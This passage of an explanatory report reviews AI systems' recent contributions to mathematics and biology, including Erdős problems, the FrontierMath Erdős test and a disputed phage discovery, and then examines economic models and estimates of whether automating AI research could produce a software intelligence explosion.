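Early claims were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems, had missed.

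In May 2026 another OpenAI model did solve a famous Erdős problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin later showed δ can be 0.014. Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper on the proof, and one of them, Timothy Gowers, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics".

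Announcements of successes leave out the failures. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Testing models on a set of problems fixed in advance avoids this omission. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom selected them for difficulty and interest, and a human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access, and had to write its proof in Lean.

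GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI, which ran the test, then made further attempts with larger budgets. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five problems at least once over all the attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each, though some of the extra money went on solving the first two again. We would expect this rise in cost if each further idea takes more effort.

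That pattern holds for one model, but a better model can quickly raise the limit. By 29 October, less than two months after the first results, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them through a single release from OpenAI.

The 6 October release consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unnamed and unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for every group of results it published. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Mathematicians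 had not confirmed the proof when the manuscripts came out.

Checking has been much slower than production. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that paper. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean has not checked.

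Several mathematicians suspected that the model had also posed some of the questions behind these results itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more than solve problems that people had given it.

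### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for interesting versions of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20. An agent noticed that the gene for one of them was beside a repeating pattern of DNA like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

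Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says they had found the repeating pattern more than a year earlier and had shared key results with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

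If Anthropic is right that no information leaked, the agents independently reached in a day a finding that specialists had kept unpublished for over a year. That would be good evidence of the agents' ability, even though they were not first. If information did leak, their search is much weaker evidence. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it leaked, partly because Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts.

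Mathematicians have raised a similar complaint. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether solutions to the equations for moving fluids always stay smooth. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denied this. Such disputes will probably become more common, because the experts best placed to make a discovery now often discuss it with a chatbot first.

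### Recombination or new ideas

This record could mean that the systems only recombine known methods, and some evidence supports that reading. The proof about unit distances relies on a deep theorem that mathematicians had already proved. In the Erdős test, each agent could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The biology agents recognised a pattern that resembles a famous one.

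The opposite reading is that these are new ideas by any standard we apply to people. None of the Erdős problems had a published solution when Epoch AI set them, and the training data of the models it tested ended before then, so Astra could not have copied its five solutions. Bloom had also chosen problems whose solution would earn a human mathematician a good publication.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because people also make new things by combining old ones. Weitzman's model of invention assumes that all new ideas arise this way. A correct proof of an open problem is new even if it only combines existing ideas, so the second reading is right about the Erdős solutions. The first reading is right that some ideas have much larger effects than others. Most mathematicians prove theorems with existing methods, while a few introduce a concept that others use for centuries,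 as Évariste Galois did when he studied equations through the symmetries of their solutions. None of the results described here clearly introduces such a concept. But mathematicians have hardly begun to read the 722 manuscripts, and a concept's importance often becomes clear only when other people use it. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the unit-distance proof has already inspired further work, which is the right sort of evidence, though it comes from the company.

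Deutsch would ask for more, since his standard requires a system to choose a problem and create an explanation that solves it. A proof that a conjecture is false may not explain anything outside mathematics, and in most of these cases people chose the problem. The NeurIPS experiment came closer to testing this, and the agents failed.

AI systems have apparently solved hundreds of mathematical problems that experts had left open, with a few hours of computing each. Epoch AI points out that many Erdős problems had never attracted much attention, so those problems probably stayed open because the people able to solve them had too little time to try. This is evidence against the claim that ideas are running out, at least in mathematics, and it suggests that some ideas are hard to find only because few people can look for them.

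### Whether more papers mean more understanding

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of Kirgis's co-authors, think AI could increase research output and still slow science down. In their 2025 essay "Could AI Slow Science?", they observe that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, held steady or slowed. They call this the *production–progress paradox*. If a shortage of papers isn't holding science back, using AI to write more won't help, and they compare doing so to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

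They also argue that extra papers could do harm. Scientists can read only so much, and when a field produces too many papers they tend to keep to familiar work, so unusual ideas are less likely to be noticed. AI can also improve a theory's predictions without making the theory any truer. Ancient astronomers did this by adding circles to a model with the Earth at the centre. A machine that added circles quickly might have made that model accurate enough to delay the discovery that the Earth goes round the sun.

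The reception of OpenAI's manuscripts fits the first worry. If checking each of the 372 groups of results took two weeks, one expert would need more than 14 years to check them all. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. A mathematician writing in Information Age describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

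One reply is that the paradox does not show that more papers caused less progress. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant as the total grew. That is disappointing given the money spent, but it isn't a decline, and there might have been fewer breakthroughs with fewer papers. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that if output grows so much without more breakthroughs, something other than output must be the limit. That seems right, although the burden of knowledge would produce the same pattern.

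AI may also reduce that burden. In 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems that the keeper of the catalogue had missed, though it did not solve the problems itself. Finding forgotten papers is one way to deal with having too many. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the OpenAI manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than before. It is less certain whether AI can also judge which papers deserve attention. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers focused too much on technical correctness and too little on novelty. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews, but both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

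Understanding can also come after a result. The unit-distance proof was only 18 pages long, and within months mathematicians had explained it, sharpened it and started to build on it. They could do this because it was one proof of a famous conjecture and OpenAI had sent it to experts privately before announcing it. With hundreds of results at once, most will have to wait for someone to read them. Until then, a Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but this doesn't mean anyone understands why. The formal version of the unit-distance proof is 1.2 million lines of code.

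## How the cost of ideas enters forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters who expect AI systems to do research have to consider both that the supply of artificial researchers may grow very fast and that each further idea may take more research to find. The balance between these trends matters most in AI research itself, because better software can supply more researchers, who can then improve the software again. A *software intelligence explosion* is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

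### The threshold at r = 1

Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on the two exponents in the idea production function,

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. In the past, S was a number of people, and it grew for reasons outside the equation. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computing power that one artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives, apart from a constant,

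growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Doubling A multiplies the pace by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β, exceed 1. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate.

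Small differences around the threshold add up. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling | 13% less than the last | 15% more than the last |
| Pace after ten doublings | 4 times the starting pace | a quarter of the starting pace |
| Time taken by ten doublings | about 3 years | about 10 years |

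At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. If r is below 1, AI can still contribute to AI research, but its contribution can't keep progress accelerating unless something else, such as the supply of chips, also grows.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field and compared it with how fast the field's algorithms became more efficient. All three central estimates were above 1. Tadepalli lists two of them alongside other published estimates, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Davidson and Houlden wrote Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates AI progress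 after AI has automated AI research.

| Field | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI companies | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and it relies on a poor measure of research effort, a count of papers on language that misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), an idea that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think including university research might raise r, because universities have probably added researchers and computing power more slowly than companies. The same progress would then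 have come from slower growth in effort.

Another problem is that some of the measured gains depended on companies using more compute each year, which makes the estimates of r too high for a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates also leave out progress in post-training, and including it would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on papers. In natural logarithms, OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 a year after ChatGPT came out, its spending on compute by 1.3, and the efficiency of language models by 1.1. If compute is given a weight of two-thirds in research input and staff one-third, input grew by about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96. Their two estimates of r for the same technology therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

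In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what would happen if the higher estimates were right. The group of more than 20 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months.

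The 17-month estimate depends on doubtful inputs. The starting figure of 4.5 months comes from the 2025 study of AI benchmarks, which gave a very wide range. If the first doubling took 8.4 months, as the 2024 study of language models found, the same calculation would give about 32 months.

A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers working at once make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. Whether progress accelerates depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so it would still accelerate, but more slowly because the difference between them would be smaller.

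### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run. The calculation so far has ignored this limit. Ho and Whitfill show how much it could matter using a common formula for research input, K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. With K fixed, doubling research input takes eight times as much labour. This divides r by three and brings all their estimates below 1, with the one for language models falling from 1.89 to 0.63.

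That formula assumes a value of 1 for the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. With raw compute as the input, the paper estimates a σ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

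But an AI company with larger models needs larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

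The data can't settle which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which the second analysis needs to vary. The result near zero may come mostly from the assumption.

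Some independent evidence supports the second analysis. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so small experiments would have understated it. But researchers may get better at predicting large runs from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. A one-off improvement in these predictions would not remove the bottleneck, but steady improvement could.

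Even a firm ceiling might be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, gives an example in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make AI software progress about 30 times faster, equivalent to a decade's progress in four months. This corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the greatest possible speed-up is 2^(σ ÷ (1−σ)), which is

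- 2 times if σ is 0.5,
- 4 times if σ is 0.67,
- 32 times if σ is 0.83, and
- about 1,000 times if σ is 0.91.

These values of σ are all below 1, so each of them would prevent endless acceleration. But the size of the maximum speed-up matters more to a forecast than whether there is a maximum, because a twofold speed-up and a thousandfold one would have very different effects on the world. The available data provide almost no evidence about how large the maximum is.

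### How many researchers can work at once

Full automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers beyond the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. If artificial researchers of expert quality need no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI's computers could run about 20 million of them, or between 2 million and 200 million given the uncertainty.

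With a jump that large, the idea production function predicts an enormous burst of progress even if r is below 1. If λ is 0.8, β is 1 and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold overnight, progress would immediately become about 250 times faster. It would then slow down, returning to its original pace only after software had improved a trillionfold.

I don't trust this prediction, because the equation allows research to go arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot factory. However many engineers arrived at the factory today, it would not be twice as productive ten minutes later. They would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of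 the production line, might let them do more of this work in parallel, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual threshold still applies. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves more slowly than AI software, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data give little idea which case applies.

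Artificial researchers would have an advantage over people here, because a new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew and needs no training. But copies of one model tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents that independently wrote seven matching pairs of research questions are a small example. To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

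The time each round of improvement takes sets another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the *generation time*. If r stays above 1, the simple equation reaches infinity on a definite date. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, this happens in less than four years. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

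The largest training runs can now take three months or more. Suppose that each doubling of software takes 13% less time than the last, starting from six months, but that no doubling can take less than three months. After five doublings, progress would level off at 16-fold a year, which is still extremely fast. Chan and colleagues note that developers can also improve a model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

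Ord also shows that progress can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. If the number of digits in A doubled every year, A would go from about 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. So rejecting the infinite curve as absurd doesn't rule out accelerating progress. Physics limits how efficient software can be, so r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

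### More researchers or better ones

Better software might let the same chips run more copies of an artificial researcher, or it might make each copy more capable. The threshold calculation treats these two gains as interchangeable. Ho and Whitfill doubt that they are, since an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have achieved very little. Ord says a model in which only efficiency improves describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

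Tadepalli separates the two kinds of improvement and concludes that an explosion needs both. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Suppose AI can instantly do 90% of the tasks in a project, but people must do the rest. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, so the project goes ten times faster, but further gains in efficiency won't speed it up. If AI instead learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the research workforce stops growing.

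To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Roughly half of the growth in time horizons came from more compute, so Tadepalli counts only the rest.

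Capability has its own return, also with a threshold of 1. Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible ranges of values, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how the ranges were chosen. The more informative result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten or more, so the forecast can't be much more certain than they are.

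The estimate for capability may be too high, because it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. The agents that worked on unpublished NeurIPS questions, for example, were good at lengthy engineering but poor at testing hypotheses. If AI systems lack judgement, longer time horizons on well-defined tasks may do less to automate research than the calculation implies. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both returns are above 1.

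### Faster progress in the wider economy

AI could transform the economy without a software intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They apply the idea production function to total factor productivity (TFP), with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. These values give an r of 0.31, so ideas in the wider economy are getting harder to find so fast that any loop of the kind described above would quickly stop.

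The necessary effort is large but finite. When human research effort grows by 4% a year, these exponents imply that TFP grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25%. The calculation for a tenfold speed-up has three steps:

1. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up. Over ten years this multiplies it by about 29.
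3. Altogether, effort has to rise by 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620 times.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it has caught up with human effort. Training runs have stopped growing and there is no software explosion, so the growth comes from more chips to run AI systems and from algorithms that improve somewhat more slowly than now. Effort still rises ten-million-fold. They calculate that TFP would rise about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. (Solving the equation exactly gives a rise of about 33-fold, or 280 years, which makes no difference to their conclusion.)

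This result is compatible with the findings of Bloom and his co-authors. Each idea takes more research effort than the last, but the supply of research grows so quickly that progress speeds up anyway. This speedup does not require r to exceed 1, because most of the extra effort comes from outside the loop. *From AGI to ASI* similarly treats the growing effort that research requires as perhaps only a minor friction once AI systems can do research themselves.

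The more serious doubt is that research may be limited by things other than thinking, such as the time drug trials take and the equipment laboratories need. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving physical inputs a 30% weight and holding them fixed. The initial jump in thinking then has to be 3.7 times larger, and thinking has to grow 43% faster afterwards. They round the total requirement up to 10,000-fold, still far less than ten-million-fold. They also expect mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation to advance even if slower fields lag behind.

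MacAskill and Moorhouse give a less favourable formula in a footnote. In it, progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers soon run out of tasks they can do at the same time. With ten million times the effort, annual TFP growth reaches 19.6%, about 13 times the starting rate of 1.5%. If effort rises steadily to that level over the decade, growth averages about 10.6%, and the ten years bring about 70 years of progress. This assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, so the true result would be lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this formula. Their forecast therefore depends more on how well research divides among many workers than on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

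Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two sources of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of other research. They find that tasks AI can't do would not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Ord's work suggests that the infinite result is best read as meaning that growth would become very rapid before reaching some limit.

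### Waiting for a missing idea

In all these models, research effort produces many improvements at a predictable average rate. The missing-idea claim needs a different kind of model because it concerns a single insight, which someone either has had or hasn't. The simplest such model uses a constant chance p that someone will have the idea in any given year, so the chance that it is still missing after n years is (1 − p)^n.

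| Yearly chance | Chance that someone finds it within 10 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 69 |
| 5% | 40% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 7 |

In this model, the expected wait for the idea doesn't get shorter as time passes. If the chance of finding it is 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years, and after 20 years without success the average remaining wait is still 20 years. This fits Deutsch's view that a programmer could have the idea next week or not for a very long time.

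Any particular value of p is hard to justify because there are no past successes to count. One traditional method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success in the next year, after n years without any, as 1 ÷ (n + 2). If researchers began looking in 1956, when AI became a named field, the rule gives 1.4% a year after 70 years of failure, and even odds in about 50 years. If the search began in earnest with deep learning in 2012, the rule gives 6% a year and even odds in about 11 years. The choice of starting date alone changes the forecast by almost 40 years.

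The yearly chance of finding the idea might not be constant either. AI companies' research inputs have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If a 1% yearly chance grew at the same rate, the chance of someone finding the idea within five years would be almost 50%, compared with 5% if the yearly chance stayed constant. Deutsch would reply that the extra research doesn't help, because most of it is aimed at the wrong problem. A forecaster who uses the larger figure is assuming that Deutsch is wrong about that.

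A forecaster also has to estimate how likely it is that AGI requires a new idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that present methods will produce AGI within ten years, and otherwise a 5% chance each year of the necessary breakthrough, which amounts to about 40% over the decade. If AGI follows immediately from the breakthrough, the chance of AGI within ten years is 50% + 50% × 40%, or 70%. Halving the yearly chance of a breakthrough lowers this to about 61%, while halving the chance that present methods are enough lowers it to about 55%.

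The missing element may also be an ability that improves gradually. Many AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that AI systems lack creativity. Two of them thought that producing ideas was easy and telling good ones from bad was hard. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal, so judging them is a valuable skill that is very hard to capture. If training can improve that judgement a little at a time, a model of steady progress describes it better than one in which progress depends on a breakthrough.

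The missing-idea claim and the threshold affect different parts of a forecast. If AI can't do some essential part of research until somebody has a new idea, an explosion can't start until then. The value of r determines what happens afterwards. A person can therefore consistently believe that AGI is decades away and that progress would be extremely fast once it arrived.

### Forecasts and the companies' own figures

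Forecasts of transformative AI differ partly because forecasters make different assumptions about ideas. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate nearly all AI research within a few years, according to Tadepalli. In its 2025 forecast, much of the later acceleration comes from AI systems that are better than any person at choosing which research to pursue. The forecast gives little weight to the possibility that progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet, and it assumes AI will acquire good judgement in the ordinary course of progress.

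Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in METR's time horizons to suggest that, by mid-2028, AI might complete research projects lasting several months. They call such extrapolations tentative. The method assumes a continued supply of whatever ideas have sustained the trend. They also take seriously the possibility of complete automation within a few years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious about dates. They think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, though it could happen much sooner. They see a roughly even chance that AI would then cause accelerating progress in its own software.

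Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give no date in a note for METR (2026). They say that shortages of data, compute or experiments could each make an acceleration fade, but that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these. They therefore "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than predicting one, and they describe their choice of numbers as "very loose". They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable, which is also what r is meant to capture.

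These forecasts are only partly independent of one another. Davidson worked on four of the studies described here, and Whitfill on at least three. Most of the others use the same few estimates of algorithmic progress, so an error in those estimates would affect nearly all the forecasts.

AI companies have the best evidence, but they publish only some of it. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This is weak evidence about the speed of research, because planning, testing and correcting code may be slow even when writing it is quick. A more useful figure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic says this rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The company divided the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each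 by the staff time it takes, but it has not published the list or the individual ratings.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies only a modest acceleration so far. If every kind of task is necessary and people still do the other 74% at the same speed, moving all the staff to those tasks would increase research by at most 35%. If AI did 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold increase, so most of the effect would come late, when AI takes over the last and probably hardest tasks. Some of these remain, since in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra fails some problems in debugging AI research that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.
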